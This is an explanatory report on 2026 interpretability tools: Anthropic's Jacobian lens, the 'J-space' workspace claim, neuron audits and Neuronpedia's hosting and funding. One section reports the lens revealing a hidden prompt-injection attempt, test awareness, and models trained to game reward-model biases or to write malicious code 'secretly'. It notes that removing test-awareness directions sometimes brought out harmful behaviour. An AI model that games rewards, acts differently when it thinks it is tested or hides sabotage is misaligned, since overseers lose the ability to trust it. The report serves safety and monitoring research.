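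The swap is a gentler intervention than those in the Dallas experiment on Gemma, where Hanna and colleagues multiplied the California features by ten, because it gives "ant" the strength that "spider" already had. Swapping also works on words the model has planned. Sonnet completed "The soldier marched into the night" with "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The swap had also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", an effect that Anthropic's researchers had looked for in Claude 3.5 Haiku and others had failed to find in small open models.

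Across 50 factual questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step for a random alternative of the same kind produced the matching answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This result could be misleading if the direction for an unspoken step, such as "spider", contained some of the direction for its answer, "8". To check, the team swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number.

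The lens gave similar results on arithmetic. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens ranked 21, 42 and 49 first at successively later layers.

### The workspace claim

Global workspace theory holds that the brain runs many specialized processes in parallel, most of them outside awareness. Information becomes conscious, meaning that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a shared store that many of these processes can read. The store is small, so pieces of information compete for a place in it.

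Gurnee and colleagues claim that language models have developed something with a similar function. They call it the J-space and define it as the set of activations that a few word directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to. They tested five properties that the theory attributes to conscious information:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report it | Swap the item that Sonnet has chosen in a category, using only the J-space part of each concept or only the rest | The new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the rest |
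| The model can control it | Ask Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting | "orange" led the lens readout; without such an instruction, target concepts almost never appeared |
| It carries reasoning | Swap the unspoken step in a question | 70% success on Sonnet |
| Many processes can use it | Make one swap, such as France for China, in prompts that ask for different facts | 76 of 192 trials succeeded, and 101 at double strength |
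| Routine processing does without it | Swap Spanish for French while Sonnet works on a Spanish passage | Sonnet named French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author in it, but went on writing Spanish |

The lens selects directions by their effect on words, so the link with verbal report is partly built in, as the team says. The other results in the table are less predictable. The J-space part made up only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept's representation, yet it had nearly all the influence on what Sonnet reported. The team found the same imbalance in reasoning. It located the unspoken steps by averaging activations, without the lens, and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering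 the J-space at later layers.

The test of many uses gave the weakest result, with a success rate of 40% at normal strength. Swaps worked well for countries but badly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them along directions that the lens misses.

To remove the J-space altogether, the team deleted the ten most active word directions at every token, sparing words that the model was about to say. Sonnet could still classify sentiment, extract answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the heaviest deletion, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it did worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably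 because the intermediate results were then in the text.

With depth rescaled from 0 to 100, the contents of the J-space made sense only from about layer 38 to layer 92. Before that the readouts were mostly noise, and after it they turned into predictions of the next word. About 25 word directions were meaningfully active at a time, and they never explained more than 10% of the variance of the activations. When the researchers fed the model a blend of two country names, the activation in early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38 it settled on one country or the other, and the team could see this without using the lens. Workspace theorists predict a similar all-or-none step, called ignition, when information enters awareness.

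The team does not claim that a language model reproduces the brain's architecture. A model has no clearly separate processors that compete for entry to a workspace, and information moves through its layers once per token, whereas signals in the brain also travel back. The team also takes no position on subjective experience. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), compares the J-space with what neuroscientists and philosophers call consciously accessible activity. Hugging Face's independent explainer, *J-Space*, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

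In one experiment, Sonnet's accounts of its own stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical when the team deleted part of the J-space. So did its descriptions of a person opening a letter from someone long out of touch. The J-space therefore supports vivid writing about experience in general, so the change in Sonnet's self-descriptions is poor evidence that they reported anything.

### Reading what Claude doesn't write

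The lens appeals to safety researchers mainly because it picks up things that the model's output doesn't mention. When Claude read search results that contained a hidden instruction, the lens showed that Claude had recognized an attempt to hijack it. In staged safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared, and removing the directions for those words sometimes brought out harmful behavior that the model had not shown before. In a model trained to cater to the biases of reward models, like the altered Haiku in Anthropic's auditing game, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In another, trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

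The team also applied the idea to training. If a model's unspoken reasoning uses words that it might say, then teaching it what to say about a situation should change how it acts there. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved in conversations that nobody interrupted, and most of the improvement disappeared when they deleted the new concepts from its J-space.

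### The release

Anthropic published the method along with interactive readouts for Claude, but Claude's weights remain closed, so outsiders can't fit a lens to it or repeat the swaps. Neuronpedia hosted a version for open-weight models from the start. Lin and Chanin reported in *Welcome to the J-Space* (July 10, 2026) that the site had grown from two models to twelve within a week, drawn from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Visitors can run the spider prompt on Qwen, see "spiders" at the top of the list and make swaps. Lin and Chanin found that it was easy to make the swaps too strong in smaller models, and they got the intended answer by swapping at fewer layers.

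The code is on GitHub, and Neuronpedia also offers ready-made lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B. Lin and Chanin asked others to contribute more lenses, particularly for larger models and other model families. The request is realistic because fitting a lens takes little compute. For each prompt, a researcher runs one backward pass, the computation that measures slopes, for each number in an activation. In the team's own tests, ten prompts worked almost as well as a thousand.

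### Nanda's review and the first reproductions

Anthropic asked outsiders to comment on the paper before it came out. They included Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the best-known biological version of global workspace theory (Anthropic, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several rounds of discussion with Lindsey in May and June. Anthropic's team revised the paper partly in response to their queries, so the two helped to shape the final experiments they comment on.

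In a public review written at Anthropic's request, Nanda distinguished the paper's main finding from its name. He considered the important result to be strong evidence that models have a working memory, a set of directions where they store intermediate results for many later steps to use. He had expected something like this because a model that works out (3 + 4) × 2 in one pass has to keep the 7 somewhere, and the residual stream is the only route between layers. If many parts of the model need the same concept, it is efficient for them all to use the same direction.

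Nanda had looked for simpler explanations of the swaps. For instance, the direction for "Paris" might be roughly "France" plus "capital city", so a model could answer a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne without taking two steps. Anthropic's comparison of swap depths persuaded him that this was unlikely. He also found the rhyme experiment convincing, as well as one in which Claude had to choose between A and B. The prompt included a history of choices in which the last outcome had made Claude happy or sad, and the lens showed "repeat" or "switch" on the prompt's final full stop. Swapping those concepts reversed the choice. Nanda could think of no good reason for a full stop to carry that information unless the model was storing a decision for later use.

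He has more reservations about the lens than about the working memory. The lens can only name concepts that correspond to a single token, while a model may well have a direction for twenty-two even if it writes the number as two digits. Averaging Jacobians over ordinary text is crude, so he expects the lens to miss some concepts and to list others that aren't there. These errors should matter more when researchers edit activations than when they read them, since an edit removes only part of a concept and adds noise. He is also wary of the experiments that deleted signs of test awareness, because preventing a model from writing words such as "fake" could change the rest of its answer. He thinks the training experiment was a good idea, but one that many other theories would also have suggested.

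Nanda had already repeated parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B with two MATS participants, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using an advance draft. They fitted the lens on 25 passages of 128 tokens and reproduced several of the experiments. In some of their prompts, though, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, unlike in Anthropic's results for Claude. They also tried a model with 397 billion parameters, where four prompts took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips. The lens scored reasonably on their tests, though they did not check these closely. By comparison, Anthropic used 576 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for one natural language autoencoder on Gemma 3 27B, a model less than a tenth as large.

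Nanda's team got an unexpected result from Qwen's vocabulary. Many of its Chinese tokens stand for whole phrases, so the lens can name more complicated ideas in Qwen than in a model with mostly English tokens. On ambiguous text, the readout included Chinese phrases for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, these phrases appeared shortly before "song" and "poem". They were less common when the prompt had already made the genre clear, and pushing the model away from them made it worse at working out the context. The team calls this preliminary and chose its published examples by hand. If the result holds up, the lens can show which operation a model is about to perform as well as the facts it is holding.

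An outside test of Neuronpedia's lens for Qwen2.5 7B had less encouraging results. The tester used a model that sometimes followed hints without admitting it and measured how well the lens identified those cases. The lens scored 0.746 on new data, compared with 0.690 for a classifier that only counted words in the transcript. This lead was smaller than the one the tester had decided in advance would count as a success. The test did not support Nanda's worry about false alarms, because the lens scored close to chance on control texts in which nothing was hidden.

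Nanda considers the lens about as useful as a sparse autoencoder and easier to work with. It takes less compute to make and requires fewer choices from the researcher, but it covers fewer concepts. In Anthropic's earlier tests with an automated auditing agent, the lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and matched NLAs in some settings, but was much worse at explaining why a model switched languages or gamed its rewards. Nanda recommends the lens for getting a first idea of why a model did something odd, and other methods for checking that idea.

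### HeadVis

The J-lens shows which concepts a model is representing but not how it computed them. Much of that computation happens in attention heads, which Anthropic's original attribution graphs could not explain. HeadVis, a browser for individual heads, appeared on Neuronpedia in June 2026, a month before the lens. It shows statistics and example texts for each head. Since July, visitors have been able to enter their own text and share the result.

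Someone with a guess about what a head does can write a sentence that could prove the guess wrong and see where the head attends. Lin and Chanin demonstrate this by testing for an induction head, the kind that repeats "Sally" after a second "Aunt". The July update also fixed an error in which HeadVis assigned heads to the wrong layers in some Qwen models, which use full attention only in every fourth layer.

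### Neurons again

By this time some researchers were already questioning whether they needed a substitute for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons of a model's MLP layers are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features, so describing a computation in neurons need not require a longer list of parts. The team used this finding to build a way of tracing circuits through the neurons themselves, without a transcoder. Arora and Wu had also led AxBench, the benchmark on which Gemma Scope features did poorly.

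Cammarata made a broader argument on October 15 in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which disputed the view that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He had helped create that view. In 2020 he co-wrote an influential paper on neurons in image models, which described a neuron in Google's image-recognition model InceptionV1 that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this neuron as standard evidence for the view. In 2023 he worked on OpenAI's project to have GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

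Looking at the same images again, Cammarata saw that a cat's face and a car at an angle both form a V. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and the corner of a pool table, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These extra images help test the explanation, because one invented to connect cats and cars could easily fail on anything else. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on October 30 to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share.

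He calls the pattern recursive generalization: a neuron begins with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another, in a large language model, responded to "pr", some scrambled-looking web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words there too. Under superposition, the concepts sharing a neuron would be unrelated.

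### What the new audits counted

Cammarata used AI tools to re-examine GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The 2023 project had interpreted 1.7% of all the model's neurons. The sampling error on the new figure is about four percentage points either way, too small to explain the difference.

The two percentages measure different things. The 2023 figure depended on how well a short description predicted a neuron's values. The new audit asked whether a neuron has one main meaning, allowing for offshoots of that meaning. A neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" could pass the new test but fail the old one, because a short label would have predicted its values badly. Better labelling tools must explain part of the rise, but nobody has shown how much. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7%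 with the results for newer models.

The most striking numbers come from Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model. Cammarata's preliminary audit divides each neuron into poles, its positive and negative values, and sorts them as follows:

| Poles in Qwen3 32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% |

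A neuron's two poles can have unrelated jobs, one for each sign, and each pole will still count as having a single job. If the 90% of poles that meet this standard were spread at random across neurons, both poles would meet it in only about 81% of neurons. Counting poles separately makes sense when both signs carry meaning, as Lin and colleagues had found in OpenAI's weight-sparse model, but it makes the figure harder to compare with the 70% for GPT-2 XL.

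Model size may explain some of the conflict with earlier work. Anthropic's 2023 study, in which the median neuron got the lowest possible rating, used a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Cammarata found that larger models have narrower neurons, and one of his examples tracks the righteous satisfaction of a bargain that turns out better than the expensive version. A network with hundreds of thousands of neurons has room for one that specific, unlike a network with 512. He says he found similar results in models with trillions of parameters. The evidence was to follow in a technical companion paper, and until it appears, other researchers have only his summary to judge.

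### Nanda's objections

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Huang and colleagues had found a similar problem with OpenAI's 2023 labels. "V shape" is a good label only if the neuron responds to most V shapes, so it isn't enough to show that cats and cars have something in common.

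He also doubts that readable neurons would let anyone guarantee what a model is doing. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects and one for socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when they are active together. Knowing what each neuron usually means would not reveal the plan, because it would lie in the combination. The same objection applies to autoencoder features, which are also labeled one at a time.

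Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates. Each neuron that researchers explain narrows down what its neighbors can mean, as in a crossword, so explaining the whole network may be easier than finding one vague concept in it. He expects "deception" to turn out to be a group of smaller mechanisms that nobody would think to look for. He calls his most optimistic claim, that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

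Several OpenAI employees called the essay historic, but many interpretability researchers thought it was merely fine, including Leo Gao, who had worked on both OpenAI's autoencoders and its sparse models. Part of the reason may be that specialists had already lowered their expectations of features, so news about neurons changed less for them.

### Whether the expensive dictionaries are still needed

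In November 2026, Neuronpedia released a collection of 8.6 million neurons, along with the ICA lens. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method, much older than sparse autoencoders, that engineers use to separate mixed signals, such as two voices picked up by two microphones. It finds directions along which the data vary independently, but in its ordinary form it finds no more directions than there are numbers in an activation. A sparse autoencoder can learn many times more, which is its main advantage and the reason it takes so much compute.

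If neurons are good enough, researchers avoid most of that expense. Gemma Scope 2 was expensive and works for only one family of models, whereas every model has neurons, including newly fine-tuned ones. Neurons also have no reconstruction error, so a graph of the model's own neurons has no error nodes in its MLP layers, unlike a transcoder graph, and researchers don't have to check whether a substitute works like the original.

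Neurons still need labels. Larger models have more neurons, and someone has to pay for a language model to describe each one. Neuronpedia already labels features this way, and its tools would work equally well on neurons. Such a site would matter more if the labs stopped training dictionaries, because labelling would be the only expensive part left.

Dictionaries may still be better for some jobs. The residual stream, where a model keeps its working memory, has no neurons of its own, so researchers need another way to choose directions in it. The J-lens supplies one direction for each token, but leaves out at least nine-tenths of the variance in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with sparse autoencoder features and found that only a small fraction pointed towards the J-space. Most of the others dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. A researcher can probably ignore those when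 studying what Claude is about to conclude, but needs them to study how it wraps lines at the right width. Sonnet wrapped lines without putting any number in the J-space, and the count appeared there only when someone asked for it.

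## Why the labs released through nonprofits, and what each side gave and got

Even when a release needs no trained dictionary, someone has to run the model for visitors, write the labels and keep the website working. Since 2024, Decode Research has done most of this for the public, even for releases from Google and Anthropic, which could easily have paid for their own websites. The labs also had the skill to build them, since OpenAI built a viewer for its neuron explanations in 2023 and Anthropic built one for its graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both explained why they opened their tools, but they have said much less about why a small nonprofit should run them.

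### The reasons the labs give

Google DeepMind's clearest reason for releasing its tools was cost, since few outside groups could afford to train autoencoders for every layer of a model. It also wanted outsiders to move on from tiny models, because problems such as hallucinations and jailbreaks arise only in larger ones. It hoped they would study how models reason step by step and help protect people from deceptive or manipulative AI agents.

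When Anthropic announced circuit-tracer, it justified the release by citing an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the urgent need to understand AI systems before they become much more capable. Anthropic also wanted outside contributions. It published graphs that its researchers had not yet analyzed, asked the public to help find interesting circuits, and said it looked forward to extensions that would improve the tools. Within a year, other groups had released several extensions, including EleutherAI's library for training CLTs and OpenMOSS's replacement for attention layers.

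By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had lost much of its interest in autoencoder research, and it released a second suite of autoencoders mainly because others might find it useful. The company also mentioned that ARENA, a training course for people who want to work on AI safety, would replace the 2024 autoencoders it used with the new ones. Beginners would therefore learn about autoencoders on Google's models.

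These reasons explain why the labs gave their components away, but not why they involved a nonprofit. A lab can upload its files itself to Hugging Face, a company whose website much of the field uses to share models, as Google DeepMind did with both suites.

### Reasons that outsiders can only infer

Of the reasons the labs did not state, the best supported is that Decode Research saved them work. In early 2024, Lin told donors on Manifund, a charitable funding site, that making and storing a page for every feature was a hard engineering problem that labs could avoid by using Neuronpedia. This was a sales pitch, but the later workload supports it. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* records that Decode Research planned 40 million feature pages with machine-written labels for Gemma Scope. Anthropic also credits Decode Research with building the web version of circuit-tracer.

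Anthropic may also have wanted to publish its methods without opening Claude. Its most striking results, on rhyme planning, test awareness and the spider question, all came from Claude, while the components it released run on models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. Anthropic could have built its own website where visitors could query Claude's features without getting the weights. Using Neuronpedia meant it didn't have to decide whether to offer that, because an outside host can only run models it can download. Claude did stay closed, but it is a guess that Anthropic chose the arrangement for this reason. The Assistant Axis doesn't fit the explanation well, because the researchers studied open models from the start and outsiders can repeat the experiments.

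Some evidence suggests that recruitment was a motive. Public tools let a lab see who does good work with them, and a few careers follow that pattern. Ferrando and Obeso, who used Gemma Scope to find the features for known and unknown names, are among the people Google DeepMind thanked in its 2024 announcement. Kantamneni tested Gemma Scope while at MIT and later helped write Anthropic's paper on NLAs. His case also shows that the lab that pays for a tool may not be the one that gains from it. Programs such as MATS and the Anthropic Fellows would bring promising researchers to the labs even without public tools.

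Google DeepMind said it wanted Gemma 2 to be the best family of models for open interpretability research, which suggests an interest in its reputation. But publicity was probably not its only motive, since it let the same team publish its disappointing results with the suite in March 2025.

### Who did what

The labs' announcements give no prices for hosting, so the funding column below shows whose staff, computers or programs did the work.

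| Release | Code | Trained components | Website | Funding | Not released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron explanations, 2023 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's viewer; later Neuronpedia for GPT-2 small | OpenAI | GPT-4, which wrote the explanations |
| GPT-2 small autoencoders, 2024 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's viewer; Neuronpedia | OpenAI | The GPT-4 autoencoder |
| Gemma Scope, 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Neuronpedia | Google DeepMind for training; Decode Research sought a grant for labels | Recorded activations and training text |
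| Circuit-tracer, 2025 | Two Anthropic Fellows | Google DeepMind for Gemma at launch; the Fellows for later CLTs | Neuronpedia | Anthropic Fellows program; Google DeepMind for its transcoders | Claude 3.5 Haiku and its transcoder |
| Gemma Scope 2, 2025 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Neuronpedia | Google DeepMind | Recorded activations |
| Assistant Axis, January 2026 | Lu and colleagues | Lu and colleagues | Neuronpedia | MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program | No closed model involved |
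| Weight-sparse transformers, 2025–26 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Neuronpedia, for one model | OpenAI | Original training text |
| NLAs, May 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, for four open models | Neuronpedia, for two of the four | Anthropic | Pairs for Claude; evaluation code |
| Jacobian lens, July 2026 | Anthropic | Decode Research offers lenses for 36 open models | Neuronpedia | Anthropic for the research | Claude's weights, which a lens needs |

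The labs did nearly all the expensive training, while Decode Research supplied servers, labels and an interface. Because the pieces are available on one site, a single result can combine work from several organizations. A visitor who draws the Dallas graph uses a Google model, transcoders that Google DeepMind trained, a method from Anthropic, a program by two Anthropic Fellows, and labels from Decode Research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have had to arrange much of this collaboration between themselves if each had run its own site.

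### Releases that began elsewhere

Other makers of autoencoders published them without a nonprofit partner at first. Alibaba's Qwen-Scope most resembles Gemma Scope, because in both cases a company trained autoencoders for its own open-weight models. Goodfire announced autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B on its own blog on January 10, 2025. OpenMOSS, a university team, trained Llama Scope for Llama 3.1 8B and later made a second set for a version of that model that DeepSeek had further trained to reason.

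All of them reached Neuronpedia anyway, and the site lists them alongside the releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. A maker that publishes alone can therefore still get a place on the site, though perhaps a later or smaller one. Gemma Scope had its demonstration on the day of release. Lin and Chanin added one middle layer from Qwen-Scope for each of three Qwen 3.5 models in May 2026. A post on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, had Llama 3.3 70B in its title in November 2025, ten months after Goodfire's announcement, so visitors may have waited that long to browse those features.

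Goodfire also has a different relationship with other labs because interpretability is its business. In April 2025 it raised $50 million in a round led by Menlo Ventures that included Anthropic. The money was for research and for developing Ember, a platform Goodfire builds with its customers, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. Neuronpedia has no advertising and no plans to make money, according to its *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025). A lab that competes with Goodfire or its investors would probably find it easier to give its tools to Neuronpedia.

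### What the nonprofit added

The August 2025 joint post on circuit tracing by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues shows the value of a host that doesn't compete with the groups that wrote the post. Goodfire's own page for it just links to Neuronpedia.

Decode Research also got different groups to use the same file formats. For attribution graphs, Lin started from the format Anthropic already used and published a checker that lists errors and missing fields in a file. Goodfire's researchers could then upload a graph of GPT-2 small, and EleutherAI's could upload one of a different small model, even though each group had its own software. Visitors can label, group and share parts of these graphs, as they can with graphs made on the site.

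In August 2026, Decode Research released interp-engine, the program that runs the models behind Neuronpedia's tools. It gives 34 places inside a model the same names in every architecture, so a researcher can compare Gemma with Qwen without rewriting the experiment. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing* that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's standard Transformers library on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a large open-weight model. In a demonstration of the Jacobian lens on that model, interp-engine finished about seven times faster. Decode Research ran these tests itself, but it also compared the program's outputs with those of other engines on more than 50 models and published the comparison scripts. Some of the errors it found were in the other engines.

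Neuronpedia can also fill gaps the labs leave. Google DeepMind trained the autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, but the set Neuronpedia lists for Gemma 4 comes from David Chanin, who develops SAELens for Decode Research. In July 2026, the site added an NLA that Andy Xu, an outside contributor, had trained for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, much smaller than any Anthropic had used. Lin and Chanin found the NLA surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not get it to show a planned rhyme.

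Neuronpedia depends on the labs for its material, but it has published unflattering things about them several times. It hosts the concepts from AxBench, a study whose title states that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. It also warns visitors that NLAs can confabulate and that its labels for OpenAI's sparse model still need validation. Lin showed one sign of deference when he at first gave few details about the Gemma Scope labels in his grant application because he thought Google DeepMind might not want them public. When Austin Chen of Manifund asked for more openness, Lin realized that the project was already public and added the details.

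### Who pays for Neuronpedia

Decode Research receives its donations through its host, Ashgro. The early budget was small and mostly paid for one person. In early 2024, Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year:

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Taxes | $90,000 a year |
| Lin's living costs | $5,000–7,000 a month |
| Servers and databases | $3,000–5,000 a month |
| Contractors and other help | $3,000 a month |

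By February 9, 2024, Lin had used up his earlier grants and was paying the bills himself. At that point the site ran GPT-2 small on ordinary processors, because renting graphics chips for even the larger GPT-2 XL was too expensive. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from advanced technology, soon funded him. Lin had also applied to a grant program run by OpenAI, but in his updates to donors he mentions only the Long-Term Future Fund's decision. The site has since run models such as Llama 3.3 70B, so its computing bill must have grown many times over.

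The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which helps donors choose projects, lists a later grant of $133,000 from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to Decode Research in its 2024 round. That is about half of Lin's estimate for one year with himself as the only full-time worker. The fund's lists for its 2025 and 2026 rounds do not include Decode Research.

Neuronpedia also lists the foundation Open Philanthropy, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic as supporters. It gives no amounts, so Anthropic's support could be anything from a token sum to a large share of the budget. Lin did not mention Anthropic among the main contributors he thanked in March 2025, two months before their first joint release, so its support probably began with that project or later. Google DeepMind is not listed, but the list ends with "and others".

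The funding of the Gemma Scope labels is the best-documented case. Decode Research had made about 20% of the 40 million pages when it applied for a grant to cover the computing for the rest. It had settled the amount in advance and expected to make no profit. Nanda, whose DeepMind team had trained the autoencoders, wrote that he had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it. He wrote this as someone who recommends or makes grants through Manifund, so it is not evidence that Google paid. If Google did not, it released more than 30 million features and left a nonprofit to find donors for the labels. By March 2025 Neuronpedia had more than 50 million explanations in total, so Decode Research presumably finished most of the work.

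### A small team

Decode Research lost both Bloom and Tigges, who was its science lead when circuit-tracer came out in May 2025. Only Lin remained of the three people who had built the Gemma Scope demonstration. Nanda, a DeepMind researcher, regretted that Tigges was leaving because Tigges had been the main person there with a research background. Nanda then asked Chanin, who had studied feature absorption, to apply for a grant and funded it in full, according to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research projects*.

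The project also relies on people who work elsewhere. Hanna maintains circuit-tracer, and others wrote the nnsight software that ran many of the site's models in early 2026. Chanin and colleagues describe such contributors as doing "the real work behind the scenes". Interp-engine reduces this dependence, but the small team now has another large program to maintain. Lin says he built it with AI assistance that people directed and checked, which may explain how so few people could build it.

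Users see the effects as delays. Google DeepMind finished the weights for Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, but 40 days after the release, Decode Research was still uploading labels and example texts for some of the models. It hoped to finish by February 14. In June 2025, Lin apologized for a backlog of outside code contributions. He had made the code open source partly so that his team would not be the bottleneck, but someone still has to review the contributions. A few months later, Neuronpedia went 14 weeks without an update post, and its team admitted that it had waited too long.

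Because everyone shares a few servers, the website also limits how much each person can use. At the default limit for NLAs, one user can get descriptions for at most 1,920 tokens an hour, so describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take more than five hours. Researchers can ask for a higher limit by email, and Lin said in 2025 that the team did not charge for this. People with access to enough hardware can also run the released code privately, but those without it, whom the website helps most, have to work within its limits. Lin expects interp-engine to allow higher limits.

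### What the usage counts measure

Lin reported that users had made almost 5,000 attribution graphs by June 13, 2025, 15 days after circuit-tracer's release. By August 6, the total had passed 7,000. Users therefore made roughly 330 graphs a day at first and about 40 a day afterwards. Much of the early use probably came from curiosity. The slower rate could still reflect valuable work, since one researcher who studies ten graphs carefully may learn more than a thousand visitors who each look at one.

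The site's record of 100,000 API calls in a day, which Lin announced at the same time, is even harder to interpret. One person could make that many calls with a short program that fetches one feature after another. A request for one label also counts the same as a request to steer a model.

Download counts would give more information about researchers who work outside the site, but they are not always available. Hugging Face does not track downloads of the ready-made lenses that Neuronpedia shares there under the MIT licence, according to Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens*. Where counts exist, they can be too high because automated tests download the same file every night, or too low because a university downloads a suite once and shares it among 50 students.

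Other large numbers measure how much material Neuronpedia offers rather than how much people use. In November 2026 it announced 1.3 million community explanations. That is over a hundred times as many as the players of Lin's original game had written, so language models probably wrote most of the newer ones. HeadVis covered more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models by June 2026, but many of those pages may never have been read.

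Citations are better evidence that someone did research with a tool, but they don't separate favorable results from unfavorable ones. AxBench and the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues both used Gemma Scope and found that simpler methods did better. A citation count would also leave out anyone who got an idea from a page on Neuronpedia, tested it with other software and cited only the model. None of these numbers measures whether a lab changed how it trains or monitors a model because of something an outsider found.

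### Could open tools speed up AI development?

Decode Research asks for donations on *Decode* by arguing that if better interpretability raised the chance of a good outcome from AI by even 0.01%, the expected number of lives saved would be very large. For a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people now alive, reducing the risk by 0.01% would save 800,000 lives on average. The argument works only if the tools make the world safer on balance. If they also helped companies build dangerous systems sooner, a resulting 0.01% increase in risk would cancel the benefit.

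Releasing these tools could speed up AI development, because understanding a model helps people improve it. Anthropic used NLAs to trace Claude's unwanted replies in Russian to faulty training examples, the kind of discovery that makes a product better. When a lab publishes such a tool, developers that do little safety work can use it too. If models then improve faster, safety researchers have less time to prepare. Google DeepMind hoped that Gemma Scope would help to reduce hallucinations, which would also make chatbots easier to sell. When Neuronpedia opened its code, Lin recommended it to startups and expected it to enable applied projects "both safety-related and not". Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind weighed this risk when announcing circuit-tracer or the Gemma Scope suites.

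One reply is that the tools are too weak to speed up capabilities work. Prompting and fine-tuning steered Gemma better than its autoencoder features did, so a company that wants a more capable model has better ways to spend its money. OpenAI's weight-sparse models are even less useful for this, since they need far more compute than ordinary ones. The argument is reasonable for the releases of 2024 and 2025, but the tools' weakness also lowers their expected safety benefit. The argument would also stop being reassuring if the tools improved, and NLAs have already helped to find a fault in a frontier model's training data.

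Who gains from each part of a release matters more. A rival lab has its own models, engineers and computers, so the published paper gives it what it needs, and it gets little extra from a website that runs Gemma 2 2B for visitors. Students and independent researchers, who lack these resources, get much more from the website. On this view, most of the risk comes from publishing the method, which the labs would probably do anyway, and hosting it adds little risk. Interp-engine is the main exception, because Lin offers it for companies' production systems as well as for research.

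Openness also helps people find a tool's errors. Zhang and Turner could train an NLA on false statements because Anthropic had released the training code, and Lek and colleagues could count unsupported claims because it had released the trained pairs. Anthropic already knew that its NLAs invent details, but other labs relying on the paper alone could have trusted the method too much. Finding such errors is the strongest reply to the worry about speed, because a safety team that believes a false description may be worse off than one with no description. This reply applies only where labs let outsiders check their tools, and outsiders still can't check the NLAs for Claude.
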